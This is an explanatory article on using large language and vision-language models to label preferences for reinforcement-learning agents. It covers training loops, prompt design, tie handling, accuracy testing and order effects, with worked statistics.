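# Using large language models to label preferences for reinforcement learning: ambiguous comparisons, inconsistent answers and double-checking

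## How an agent learns from a language model's preferences

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains a machine-learning agent on comparisons instead of a hand-written score. A judge looks at two short stretches of the agent's behaviour and picks the better one. A neural network learns to give scores that agree with the picks, and the agent then learns to behave in ways that score highly. The judge was originally a person. By the end of 2022 researchers were also giving the job to large language models, and later to vision-language models, which take images as well as text. The method is best known for training chatbots. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that people choose between two answers to the same prompt, and the chatbot trains on a score that reflects their choices. For robots and game-playing agents, the judge compares movements or situations.

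### Agents and rewards

An agent acts in an environment one step at a time. At each step it receives a *state*, a description of the situation such as the coordinates of a robot's hand and a nearby button, and chooses an action. The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent receives a number, the *reward*, after each action. A training algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the *return*, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting slightly less.

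For many tasks, nobody knows how to write a formula for the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of a robot cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, but it is not clear which function. Measuring the right quantities can also take special equipment. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) cites earlier robot projects that needed accelerometers to detect a door opening and thermal cameras to detect pouring.

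A reward formula that looks reasonable can still encourage the wrong behavior. The PEBBLE team trained a simulated two-legged walker on a standard benchmark's reward, and it reached the maximum score while walking on one leg. A second walker, trained on 200 comparisons by a person, used both legs. Comparisons are also easier to give than scores, and Christiano and colleagues found that people were much more consistent when they compared two clips than when they scored one.

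### The loop

A *trajectory segment* is a short run of consecutive states, sometimes just a single image. The *labeller* is whatever compares two segments, a *preference label* is its recorded answer, and the *reward model* is the network that learns from the labels. Many systems that use a language model as the labeller have borrowed their training loop from PEBBLE.

1. The agent acts under its current policy, and the program stores what happens in a replay buffer.
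2. Every few thousand steps the program draws pairs of segments from the buffer.
3. The labeller compares the two segments of each pair, and the program saves the pair with its label.
4. The reward model trains on the labels collected so far.
5. The program goes back through the replay buffer and replaces every stored reward with the new reward model's score.
6. The policy trains on the rescored experience, and the agent returns to step 1.

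Rescoring the buffer matters because the reward keeps changing. PEBBLE uses an algorithm called soft actor-critic (SAC), which needs less new experience because it learns from old experience many times over. Without rescoring, the policy would train on a mixture of outdated rewards from earlier reward models. Lee and colleagues found that rescoring significantly improved performance on a simulated four-legged robot. Christiano and colleagues had avoided the problem by using algorithms that learn only from fresh experience, but those algorithms need far more of it.

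PEBBLE also has a warm-up, because an untrained agent moves at random, which gives a labeller little to compare. For the first 10,000 steps, the agent learns from a substitute reward that is larger the farther a state is from other states in the buffer. By the first query, it has at least tried a range of movements.

Christiano and colleagues tried collecting all the labels at the start of training, with poor results. On the video game Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played endless identical rallies. A reward model trained only on a beginner's play captures only part of the goal, and the agent then pursues that part. The labels therefore have to be collected as the agent improves, so early in training the labeller is comparing one poor attempt with another.

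### From a label to a score

Let σ⁰ be the first segment of a pair and σ¹ the second. The label is y = 0 if the first is better and y = 1 if the second is better. The reward model gives each state a score, and the total for a segment, R₀ or R₁, is the sum of the scores of its states. A formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 turns the two totals into a probability that the first segment is the better one:

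$$P[\sigma^0 \succ \sigma^1] = \frac{e^{R_0}}{e^{R_0} + e^{R_1}}$$

The probability depends only on the difference between the totals. It is one half when the totals are equal and close to 0 or 1 when they are far apart. Similarly, the difference between two chess players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

Training looks for scores that make the recorded labels probable. It does so by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which for a single pair is

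$$L = -\big[(1-y)\,\ln P[\sigma^0 \succ \sigma^1] + y\,\ln P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0]\big]$$

When y is 0 or 1, one of the two terms is zero, which leaves the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the labeller's choice.

If the reward model currently scores every state in one ten-step segment at 0.2 and every state in another at 0.1, the totals are 2 and 1. The predicted probability that the first segment is better is then e²/(e² + e¹), or 0.73. The table shows the effect of a right and of a wrong label when the first segment really is better. The "push" is the slope of the loss, which determines how strongly one training step moves each total.

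| Label | Loss | Push on the first total | Push on the second total |
|---|---|---|---|
| y = 0 (right) | 0.31 | up, 0.27 | down, 0.27 |
| y = 1 (wrong) | 1.31 | down, 0.73 | up, 0.73 |

Both labels move the totals, but the wrong one moves them in the wrong direction and 2.7 times as strongly. The imbalance grows as the reward model becomes more confident. If the totals were 4 points apart, a right label would produce a gradient of 0.02 and a wrong one 0.98. Giving surprising labels such a large effect is useful only when the labeller is reliable. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that a person answers at random 10% of the time. The predicted probability of either answer then never falls below 5%, so no single label can produce a loss above about 3.

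Each label pushes the predicted rewards of all ten states in a segment up or down equally. The label doesn't show which moment made the segment better, so the reward model can learn this only when similar states appear in other pairs. A wrong label pushes down the predicted reward of every state in the better segment and, because a neural network generalises, of similar states elsewhere.

### People, scripts and models as labellers

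The labellers in the 2017 work were mostly contractors, who read one or two sentences about the task and then compared pairs of clips lasting one to two seconds, taking three to five seconds per pair on average. With 700 labels per task, the agents came close to what ordinary reinforcement learning achieved with the true reward on eight simulated robotics tasks. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, for which no reward formula existed, from 900 comparisons made in under an hour. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage. That is cheap for one experiment, but the cost grows when a researcher compares several algorithms on a dozen tasks with ten runs of each, and somebody has to be present throughout.

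For that reason, most later research replaced the person with a *scripted teacher*, a program that adds up the task's hidden, hand-written reward over each segment and picks the segment with the larger sum. Most of the experiments in PEBBLE used a scripted teacher. With 1,400 of these labels, its agents performed as well on three locomotion tasks as SAC trained with the true reward. A scripted teacher's labels are instant and never contradict each other. Unlike a person, it also picks a winner between two very poor segments whose rewards differ only in the third decimal place.

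In *B-Pref*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) considered such perfect answers unrealistic, so they built scripted teachers that imitated human failings. One flipped 10% of its labels, another gave more weight to the end of a clip, and others declared ties or skipped pairs in which neither clip showed anything good. Wrong labels often led to poor performance in the two algorithms tested, PEBBLE and an updated version of the 2017 method. Ties and skipped pairs did not have this effect, and on the four-legged robot they worked better than a perfect answer to every query.

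The scripted teacher is convenient for research, but it cannot be used on a new task because it needs a reward formula, which preference learning is meant to make unnecessary. A language model needs only a description of the goal. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) had Llama 2, an open language model from Meta, compare pairs of short text messages from the dungeon game NetHack, such as "The door opens." The model could decline to choose. Agents trained only on the resulting reward scored higher in the game than agents trained on the game score itself.

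Motif collected all its labels in advance from recorded play, so it went through the loop of labelling and training only once. In one task, the game gives a reward when the agent finds a character called the Oracle. Instead of finding the Oracle, agents trained on this reward together with Motif's learned to eat the corpse of a hallucinogenic monster and wait until another creature looked like the Oracle. Neither reward led to this behaviour on its own.

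*RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) used a vision-language model to label preferences in the full PEBBLE loop. For each comparison, the model was given two single images and a sentence describing the goal. On six of seven tasks, from balancing a pole to straightening a rope, agents trained on its labels did as well as or better than agents trained on labels from the task's own reward. They did better at sweeping a cube into a hole, and Wang and colleagues suspect this was because the hand-written reward also rewarded grasping the cube, which the task does not require. Scripted labels are therefore a reference for comparison, but they do not always reflect what the task's designer wanted better than a model's labels do.

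The older sources of labels are still in use. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), people compare clips and also record their reasons. *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (2026) combines easily obtained labels from a model that matches images to text with a smaller number from a more reliable source. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) takes its labelling procedure from RL-VLM-F.

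### A worked system: RL-SaLLM-F

The RL-SaLLM-F system shows the whole process, and most of its difficulties, in unusual detail. *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model* (Tu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presented it at AAMAS, a conference on autonomous agents. The system keeps the PEBBLE loop but replaces the scripted teacher with GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model from July 2024.

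The agent controls a simulated robot arm in MetaWorld, a standard collection of manipulation tasks. Tu and colleagues used eight of them:

- pressing a button
- opening a drawer
- closing a drawer
- opening a door
- unlocking a door
- opening a window
- pulling up a handle
- reaching a point in space

All positions change at random from one attempt to the next. An attempt counts as a success only if the arm reaches the goal within the step limit and maintains it until the end.

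A program writes out each segment for the language model as lists of three-dimensional coordinates for the robot's hand, the object and the target. Tu and colleagues chose coordinates over images partly because a single image cannot show whether an arm is approaching an object or moving away from it. The agent works from nearly the same information, 17 numbers per state in most tasks, which include how far the gripper is open and where things were one step earlier.

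A training run lasts 500,000 steps in the environment. Every 5,000 steps, the program draws 20 pairs of 10-step segments, until it has drawn 2,000 pairs. These pairs contain at most 40,000 states, or 8% of those the agent goes through, and the reward model has to estimate rewards for the rest. The reward model consists of three small networks, each of which scores a state between −1 and 1. The language model costs about $2.19 per run, which includes two additions to the basic loop. GPT-4o-mini compares each pair a second time with the order swapped, and it writes an imagined, better segment for the reward model to learn from.

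Tu and colleagues compared RL-SaLLM-F with PEBBLE under a scripted teacher and with SAC trained on the true reward. They treat both as reference points because both depend on this hidden reward. RL-SaLLM-F did about as well as PEBBLE overall, although it learned more slowly on some tasks. On the six tasks with reported final figures, its average success rate ranged from 57% for pulling the handle to 90% for opening the door.

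The original text defines y = 1 as a preference for the first segment, but its loss formula works only if y = 1 means a preference for the second. The description of the scripted teacher and the labelling of the imagined segments both agree with the formula. This report follows the formula, using 0 for the first segment and 1 for the second. RL-VLM-F uses the same convention and adds −1 for "no preference".

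### Where wrong labels come from

A language model makes mistakes that a scripted teacher does not, and these mistakes affect the reward model in different ways. Some are random, because a language model normally samples its answer from a range of likely ones, so the same prompt can return "first" or "second". Suppose it names the better of two segments 70 times in 100. Over many such labels, the loss is lowest when the reward model gives that segment a 0.7 probability of being better, which corresponds to a gap of 0.85 between the segments' total predicted rewards. The reward model still ranks the segments correctly, but the gap between them is smaller than it would be without the mistakes. In practice, a pair usually gets a single stored label, so only labels on other pairs with similar states can correct a mistake.

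Other mistakes repeat themselves, and collecting more labels of the same kind does not remove them. They may come from a bias. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (Nait El Barj and Sautory, 2024), GPT-4 compared routes through a maze and chose the route in second position in 56% of pairs and the first in 43%. They may also come from misreading the segments. In *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026), small open models did poorly at comparing paths across a grid, mainly because they could not count how often a path visited the goal. GPT-4.1, which could write and run a few lines of Python to count the visits, labelled all 100 pairs correctly. Errors that favour the same kind of state every time are more harmful than those that don't, because the reward model learns them as though they were part of the task.

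The last source is the pair itself. Tu and colleagues show two failed attempts to press the button. In one the hand drifts upwards, and in the other it moves back and to the left. Neither attempt is clearly better, no matter who judges them, and an agent produces many such pairs early in its training.

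## What to show the model and what to ask

Before a language model can compare two segments, a researcher has to decide what to send it, how to word the question and which answers to accept. These choices cause some wrong labels, for example when a picture leaves out the movement or a question requires careful counting.

### Text, one image or several frames

A simulator stores a segment as numbers, so the simplest option is to send those numbers to the model. In one logged query from the button-pressing task, Tu and colleagues sent GPT-4o-mini two 10-step segments as text, with 126 numbers giving the coordinates of the hand, object and target. The button's position changes between attempts, so the model has to work out how far each hand is from its own button before it can compare the segments.

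Text keeps the order of events, and therefore the direction of movement, but it leaves out whatever the coordinates do not cover. For example, the prompt for the button task omits how far the gripper is open, which would matter if the robot had to grasp something. In *PRIMT*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) warn that language models reading such lists of coordinates tend to invent key events, especially fine details of contact between objects.

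A simulator supplies the numbers that describe each state, but a camera pointed at a real robot does not, so Tu and colleagues suggest calibrating cameras to recover object positions. Cloth is harder to describe in numbers. In the folding task that Wang and colleagues used to test RL-VLM-F, the agent tracks 64 points on the cloth. Two 10-step segments would come to 3,840 numbers, and it would be hard to recognise a diagonal fold in them. Other environments need a hand-written translation from states into sentences, which *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* describes as a significant amount of manual work for each new environment. Motif avoided this work because NetHack prints its own messages.

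RL-VLM-F sends one image per segment instead, which needs no access to the simulator's state but does not show the direction of movement. This matters less when the object's position shows the progress, as with a half-open drawer. In their three MetaWorld tasks, Wang and colleagues made the robot transparent to focus the model on the object. The image then changes only when the object moves, so the model cannot reward the arm for getting closer to it. This is less of a problem because they also started every attempt with the gripper near the object.

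In its original conditions, RL-VLM-F learned to open the drawer. When Tu and colleagues ran it with the arm visible and random starting positions, the agent learned to find the handle but almost never pulled the drawer open, whereas RL-SaLLM-F learned to open it. Tu and colleagues suggest that single images carried too little information about movement. However, RL-SaLLM-F also learned from imagined segments, and its reward model used coordinates, whereas RL-VLM-F's used images. We therefore can't tell from this experiment how much of the difference came from the single images.

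For some goals, no single image can be better than another. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLM-AR3L*, built a task in which an agent must travel clockwise around a ring. Every position on the ring is equally good, so a reward model that scored positions failed to teach the task, while a network that compared the agent's current position with an earlier one succeeded. Chen and colleagues still showed their labeller only one image per segment, because they considered vision-language models less reliable with several images or video in complex scenes.

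Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback Without Reward Modeling*, showed the model the first, middle and last frames of each segment. In preliminary experiments, these three frames kept enough of the sequence for accurate judgments at an acceptable speed. A single frame gave too little detail about what the robot was doing, while thirty gave more detail but made each query much slower. With six small images per query, 10,000 comparisons took about ten hours, or 3.6 seconds each.

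Evenly spaced frames can miss a short event, such as a brief touch between the first frame and the middle one. PRIMT therefore selects the first and last frames, plus frames where the robot almost stops, its path bends sharply, or one phase of movement changes to another. A vision-language model receives these frames, while a language model receives the same segments as numerical data. If the two models' labels differ, PRIMT gives more weight to the image-based label when the frames from the two segments look very different, and to the text-based label when one segment's movement is much jerkier than the other's.

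Extra frames are useful only if the question depends on them. *CoRe* (2026) compares video clips, but the first rule in its prompt is to prefer the clip whose final frame is closer to the completed task, and another is to ignore whether the clip started correctly. The model still uses the earlier frames in a written analysis and gives each frame a completion score from 0 to 1, but the earlier frames have little influence on which clip it chooses. This suits a task like opening a drawer, where only the result matters, but not carrying a glass of water without spilling it.

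### The prompt

The RL-SaLLM-F prompt for the button task has six parts:

1. a role for the model, as a good evaluator of robot trajectories
2. the goal, which is to press a button with the robot's hand
3. an explanation of the three kinds of coordinates
4. the two segments
5. a question about whether they differ in achieving the goal, with a request for analysis
6. a question about which one does better, to be answered with 1, 2 or 0

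The analysis comes before the answer because a language model produces its response one piece at a time, and each piece depends on the text before it. If the model answers first, the analysis can't affect the choice. Asking for reasoning before an answer is called chain-of-thought prompting.

RL-VLM-F calls the model twice to compare two images. In the first call, the model receives both images and three questions: what the first image shows, what the second shows, and whether they differ in achieving the goal. In the second call, it receives the same questions and its own written answers, but not the images. It replies 0 if the first image is better, 1 if the second is better, or −1 if the written answers are inconclusive or there is no difference. Only the description of the goal changes from task to task.

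Wang and colleagues also tried asking the same three questions and then requesting the label, all in a single call. Agents trained on these labels did worse on three of the four tasks tested. The wording was almost the same, so the likely explanation is that the model skipped the questions and gave only the one-line reply. However, the comparison measured how well the agents performed, not how many labels were correct.

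A second call takes more time and money. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* uses small models and makes only one call. In that call, the model describes what the images have in common, then how they differ with respect to the goal, and finally gives the label in a fixed phrase that a program can read. For a visually complicated kitchen, the paper adds a description of the task to improve accuracy. PRIMT's prompt also has the model check its decision after giving the label and report a confidence score between 0 and 1.

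Two experiments give different impressions of how much the wording matters. Tu and colleagues added a worked answer to their button-pressing prompt, and label accuracy went from 72.3% to 71.8%. They concluded that the formulation of the query has little effect. But the worked answer seems to come from a different task, since it mentions pulling a handle, and it contains no distances. It describes positions that "gradually change" and chooses the segment that makes "a more concerted effort". An example like this shows the form of an answer, which the model could already produce, but not how to measure progress.

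Chen and colleagues tested more prompts on four models and ten tasks, with 100 image pairs per task. The shortest prompt asked which image was better, and the model had to answer with only a label. The second asked the same question in two calls, so the model could answer freely before giving a label. The third used the RL-VLM-F questions. The fourth, tested on only two of the models, was a yes-or-no question about whether the second image was more likely to achieve the goal. The table gives each model's accuracy, averaged over the ten tasks.

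| Prompt | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4.1-nano | Phi-3.5 | MiniCPM-o 2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which is better, one call | 79.1% | 56.2% | 61.3% | 57.1% |
| Which is better, two calls | 74.6% | 53.7% | 57.9% | 60.5% |
| Describe both, compare, then choose, two calls | 79.4% | 67.6% | 57.6% | 67.3% |
| Yes or no, one call | not tested | not tested | 64.3% | 62.1% |
| Yes or no, two calls | not tested | not tested | 65.7% | 61.8% |

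Each average covers 1,000 pairs, so chance alone produces an error of about 1.5 percentage points. Gemini therefore did equally well with the shortest and longest prompts. Describing the images first raised GPT-4.1-nano's accuracy by 11 points and MiniCPM's by 10. Phi-3.5, a small open model from Microsoft, did best with the yes-or-no question and lost accuracy when it had to describe the images.

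Without the descriptive questions, the second call lowered the average for three of the four models. For GPT-4.1-nano and MiniCPM, the improvement came from having to describe each image before comparing the images. Wang and colleagues' experiment could not have shown this, because both of their prompts contained the descriptive questions.

The best prompt also varied by task. Gemini's accuracy at judging progress towards killing a spider in Minecraft fell from 82% with the shortest prompt to 62% with the longest. For a football task, it rose from 73% to 87%. Each task's result has an error of four or five points, so these differences are too large to be mostly chance. A prompt needs retesting when the model or task changes. A few hundred pairs with known answers are enough to detect a ten-point difference.

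### Whether the model may decline to choose

*Robometer* (2026) evaluates labellers on pairs of robot videos with a known order. For its comparison with RL-VLM-F, it shows the model the last frame of each video and accepts only 0 or 1. Forcing a choice is reasonable here because every pair has a right answer, but pairs drawn from a learning agent's replay buffer may not have one. If the model has to choose between two equally useless movements, the reward model is trained on a guess that can't be told apart from a considered judgment.

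Most of the training systems therefore let the model decline to choose. *CoRe* accepts −1 if both videos are "similarly incomplete". RL-VLM-F and RL-SaLLM-F use the same answer when the segments are equally good and when the model cannot tell which is better. A researcher who reads the labels later cannot distinguish a real tie from a case where the image was too blurred to judge.

How often a model declares a tie depends on the task. In experiments by Luu and colleagues, Google's Gemini declared a tie for 3% of pairs in opening a drawer, about 10% in opening a door, 11% in sweeping an object into a hole, and 36% in sliding a plate to a goal. The plate task also had the most accurate labels, at 81%, compared with 69% to 70% for the others. Perhaps the model declared ties on pairs it would otherwise have got wrong, but four tasks are too few to be sure. Policies trained without the ties did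 slightly better on all four tasks.

Use of the tie option also depends on the model. On the drawer task, GPT-4o declared ties more often than the smaller GPT-4o-mini, and its labels were more accurate. Tu and colleagues interpret this as the larger model avoiding arbitrary choices between similar segments. Offering the option is therefore not enough, because a weaker model may choose a winner anyway.

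With the yes-or-no prompt, the correct answer is "no" both when the first image is better and when the two are the same. This question is simpler for a small model, but the answers don't show which pairs are ties. Chen and colleagues scored their other prompts in the same way, counting "unsure" as "the second image is not better". That was the right answer for half of their pairs, so a model that always answered "unsure" would have scored 50%. An accuracy near 50% in their results may therefore mean that the model was guessing or that it gave the same reply every time.

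A prompt can also reduce ties by including rules for breaking them. In the Darkroom test from *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice*, an agent moves around a 10-by-10 grid and earns a point for every step it spends on a goal square. The model may answer that both paths are equally good, but the prompt has rules for difficult cases. If only one path reaches the goal, that path wins. If neither does, the model should consider which would do better if the game continued, for example the one that ends fewer moves from the goal. When a task has several objectives, the prompt can also ask about each one separately.

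### Calculations that a program should do

Small open models miscounted the visits to the goal in the Darkroom grid test, even though its rules leave very little to interpretation. The four models were from the Qwen2.5 family and had between 7 and 32 billion parameters, and one specialized in mathematics. A sample response from ChatGPT shows why the counting is difficult. Each path has 100 positions, and a short Python program in the response counts the goal square 68 times in one path and 71 times in the other.

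A small counting error can reverse that comparison. Suppose a model without Python miscounts each path by a random amount with a standard deviation of 3. It would then choose the wrong path about 24% of the time, and repeating the question would often produce a different answer. The rules fix the preference and only the arithmetic varies, but to someone who sees only the answers, the model's preferences would look unstable. Some of the apparent randomness in a language model's labels comes from counting errors like these, and it disappears when a program does the counting.

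GPT-4.1 got a perfect score with the same prompt, but the test had only 100 pairs, so its true error rate could be as high as about 3%. The test changed both the model and the tool, so it does not show how much each contributed. A Qwen model with access to Python might have done just as well.

The logged button-pressing query contains a similar calculation, the distance between the hand and the object. GPT-4o-mini had no tool for it, but the distance is easy to work out from the coordinates.

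| Segment | Distance at the first step | Distance at the last step |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Second | 0.51 | 0.49 |

The first hand is closer to the object throughout but moving away, while the second is farther off but approaching. GPT-4o-mini chose the second segment in both presentation orders because the hand was getting closer, which was correct. It also criticised the first hand for staying far from the object, although the second was farther away. Including the four distances in the prompt would have made this mistake unlikely, but somebody would still have to decide whether being close matters more than getting closer.

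If that decision can be written as a formula, a language model isn't needed to label the pairs. In Darkroom, the researchers used a single line of code to count the visits and determine the correct answers for their test. The same line could give the agent its reward directly, without any comparisons. Darkroom therefore doesn't need a language model, but the result is still useful as a check on language models.

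A language model can also write the reward formula. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* summarises a 2025 comparison by Klissarov and others of several ways to get rewards from such models. Rewards written as code matched the task better than scores based on the similarity between an image and a description, but they required a useful symbolic description of the environment. Learning a reward from a model's preferences worked best overall. Tu and colleagues add that checking reward code often takes several complete training runs.

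A labeller is most useful when the relevant quantities are unavailable, for example when the input is a photograph of a folded cloth, or when nobody knows how to combine them. In the second case, a program can calculate distances and counts, and the model can judge what they mean for the goal.

A reward can be calculated exactly and still measure the wrong thing. Tu and colleagues also tested RL-SaLLM-F in simulated mazes, where the standard reward is based on the straight-line distance to the target, even though a ball can be close to the target with a wall in between. In a U-shaped maze, agents trained on this reward scored an average of 44.3, compared with 56.1 for agents trained with GPT-4o-mini's feedback. A much simpler reward, given only for reaching the target, worked about as well as the feedback, with an average of 56.0.

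## Measuring accuracy, randomness and order effects

A small change of prompt or task can change a labeller's accuracy by ten points or more, so a researcher needs to test the exact combination of labeller, prompt and task before training an agent on the labels. The test uses a reference set of pairs with known answers. Label accuracy is the share of the labeller's answers that match the known ones. Asking about the same pairs again, in both the original and the reverse order, shows how much the answers depend on chance and on position.

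### Building a reference set

The reference pairs should resemble those the agent will produce. In a simulator, a researcher can save the replay buffer from an earlier training run, draw pairs from the run's early, middle and late stages, and let the scripted teacher label them. On a new task without a reward formula, people have to label the pairs. Ten pairs from ten attempts are better than ten from one, because segments from the same attempt look alike and the labeller may make the same mistake on all of them.

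The set also needs both easy and hard pairs. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, built a benchmark called SAGE with an easy version and a hard version. Each of its 650 questions comes with six answers to compare, which come from six models of very different ability in the easy version and from a single model in the hard version. People took an average of 7.3 minutes to compare two answers from the easy version and 10.4 minutes for two from the hard version. An agent's replay buffer is more like the hard version, since attempts made under nearly the same policy tend to be similar.

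Suppose a labeller is right on 95% of easy pairs and 60% of hard ones. On a test with equal numbers of each, it would score 77.5%. If 80% of the pairs in the replay buffer are hard, only 67% of the training labels would be right. Reporting the two accuracies separately lets a researcher work out the expected accuracy for any mix of easy and hard pairs.

The better segment should also come first in half of the pairs and second in the other half. Chen and colleagues balanced their image pairs in a similar way, which exposed some labellers that were not comparing the images. Gemma 3, an open model from Google, scored exactly 50% on seven of the ten tasks. Coin flips would give exactly 50 right answers out of 100 only 8% of the time, so in those tasks the model almost certainly gave the same reply to every pair, or replies that the scoring treated as the same.

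A score far below 50% means the labeler is detecting a real difference between the images but ranking them backwards. CLIP, an older model that measures how well an image matches a description, agreed with only 7% of the reference labels for opening a drawer, while guessing would agree with about half. Reversing CLIP's labels would have made 93% of them right. Without a reference set, nobody would have known to reverse them, and the reward model would have learned to score a closed drawer higher than an open one.

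### How many pairs to test

If a labeller gets a share p of n reference pairs right, the 95% margin of error is approximately

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The table shows the margin for a measured accuracy of 70%.

| Pairs tested | Margin of error | Likely range of the true accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 12.7 points | 57% to 83% |
| 100 | 9.0 points | 61% to 79% |
| 400 | 4.5 points | 66% to 74% |
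| 1,000 | 2.8 points | 67% to 73% |
| 2,000 | 2.0 points | 68% to 72% |

A hundred pairs are enough to show that this labeller is more accurate than random guessing, but too few to tell whether it is more accurate than one that scores 75%. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many pairs. If the pairs are split into easy and hard groups, each group has a wider margin than the full set.

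A comparison of two labellers is more precise when both answer the same pairs, because only the pairs on which they differ matter. Suppose one labeller gets 70 of 100 right and the other gets 76. If they differ on six pairs, the higher scorer is right on all six, and a split that one-sided would occur by chance about 3% of the time. If they differ on 30 pairs, the higher scorer is right on 18 and the other on 12, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance 36% of the time.

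The model's answers are rarely the main expense. Feng and colleagues estimate that a cheap commercial model can make 19,500 comparisons of chatbot answers in under an hour for less than $7. Reference labels from people cost far more, so they usually limit the size of the test when there is no scripted teacher.

### When the reference is disputable

A scripted teacher picks a winner even when two segments are practically equal, so disagreeing with it about such a pair is hardly a mistake. These pairs limit the accuracy any labeller can reach. If 20% of the pairs are ties and the labeller has to choose, even a perfect labeller will match the teacher on only half of the ties and score 90% overall. A measured accuracy of 72%, close to what Tu and colleagues found for GPT-4o-mini on the button task, would then correspond to 77.5% on the pairs with a real winner.

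The true share of ties is usually unknown and can't be determined from forced-choice labels. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) prove this in *BayesJudge*, which presents a statistical method for combining conflicting judgments from people and language models. If labellers choose the first option 60% of the time and the second 40%, there may be no ties, or half of the judgments may be ties split 60:40, with 30% real preferences for the first option and 20% for the second. Both cases produce the same records, however many labels there are. In a simulation with 1,000 comparisons, 20% of them ties, the method recovered the tie rate when ties were allowed. When each tie was replaced with a random choice, the estimate stayed about ten percentage points too low.

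The reference set should allow a third answer for pairs without a clear winner. With a scripted teacher, researchers can count a pair as too close to call when the difference in reward is below a threshold, as long as they set the threshold before anyone sees the labeller's answers.

For some questions, ties are the most common answer. Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *FiRE*, had three people compare each pair of translations for faithfulness, fluency and style, with ties allowed. For style in translations from English to Chinese, the majority called 1,102 of 1,568 pairs (70%) ties, so forcing a winner would have made those labels arbitrary.

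Human reference labels also conflict with one another. Feng and colleagues asked 20 graduate students to compare answers from SAGE, showing each pair to one student in one order and to another in the reverse order. Their judgments conflicted on 14.5% of easy pairs and 33.2% of hard ones. These figures combine differences between people with any effect of order, but they show that one person's label is weak evidence about a hard pair.

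### Repeating a query and swapping the order

A labeller can contradict itself by chance or because it favours the segment in one position, and two tests are needed to separate these causes. Sending the same prompt twice measures chance variation. Swapping the order of the segments measures chance variation and position effects together, because the second answer is a new random draw and also comes from a different prompt.

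For one pair, let p be the probability that the labeller picks the better segment when it comes first, and q the probability when it comes second. If the answers are independent, the expected rates of disagreement are

$$D_{\text{repeat}} = p(1-p) + q(1-q)$$

$$D_{\text{swap}} = p(1-q) + q(1-p)$$

The repeat rate is the average for the two orders, so the full test takes four queries per pair, two in each order. Subtracting one rate from the other gives

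$$D_{\text{swap}} - D_{\text{repeat}} = (p-q)^2$$

Swaps therefore produce more disagreement than repeats only if position changes the labeller's probabilities. The table applies the formulas to five imaginary labellers.

| Labeller | Accuracy | Repeats that disagree | Swaps that disagree | Answers naming the second position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flips a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always picks the second position | 50% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
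| Right 80% of the time in either order | 80% | 32% | 32% | 50% |
| Right 60% of the time when the better segment is first, 90% when it is second | 75% | 33% | 42% | 65% |
| Always picks the worse segment | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |

Accuracy cannot distinguish the coin from the labeller that always picks the second position, but either of the other tests can. In the fourth row, the swap rate is 9 points higher than the repeat rate. The square root of that gap, 0.09, is 0.3, which is the 30-point difference between the labeller's accuracy in the two orders. Measuring a gap this small takes several hundred pairs.

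The last row shows why consistency does not replace a reference set. A labeller that always prefers the hand closest to the button, even when that hand is moving away, would pass both tests but give wrong labels.

### Why identical prompts get different answers

A language model writes its response in small pieces called tokens. At each step, it gives every possible next token a score. A program divides the scores by a setting called the temperature, converts the results to probabilities and draws one token at random according to those probabilities. If the scores for the answers "1" and "2" differ by one point, the model gives the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time at temperature 1, 88% at 0.5 and 99.3% at 0.2. At temperature 0, the program skips the draw and takes the token with the highest score.

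When the prompt asks for an analysis first, random sampling can affect the label long before the model writes it. One sampled analysis may begin with the hand's distance from the button and another with the direction the hand is moving, and the two can lead to different labels.

Even at temperature 0, the same prompt can return different answers. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the last digits of a sum. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, whereas 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A server processes requests from many users in batches, and the batch size can change how it splits up and orders the additions inside the model. If two tokens have almost equal scores, these tiny differences can change which one the model selects, and all later text then builds on that token. A long analysis has more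 tokens where this can happen than a one-word answer. A provider may also update the model behind an unchanged name, so a test should record the exact version.

A low temperature can hide a model's uncertainty. If the model gives "first" a probability of 51%, it will answer "first" nearly every time at temperature 0, and the repeat test will show almost no disagreement. The test should use the same temperature as the labeler in the training run.

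### Measured order effects

Feng and colleagues measured how often swapping the order of two chatbot answers changed the verdict, using 1,120 pairs. The judges could declare a tie, and a tie in one order with a winner in the other counted as a change.

| Model | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 76.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 44.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 25.3% |

These rates include chance variation, as the researchers point out. A judge that picked among three verdicts with equal probability, regardless of order, would contradict itself two-thirds of the time, and one that picked with unequal fixed probabilities would do so less often. Llama's rate is well above 67%, so the order must have affected its verdicts. The other two rates could come from chance or order, and only a repeat test could separate the two.

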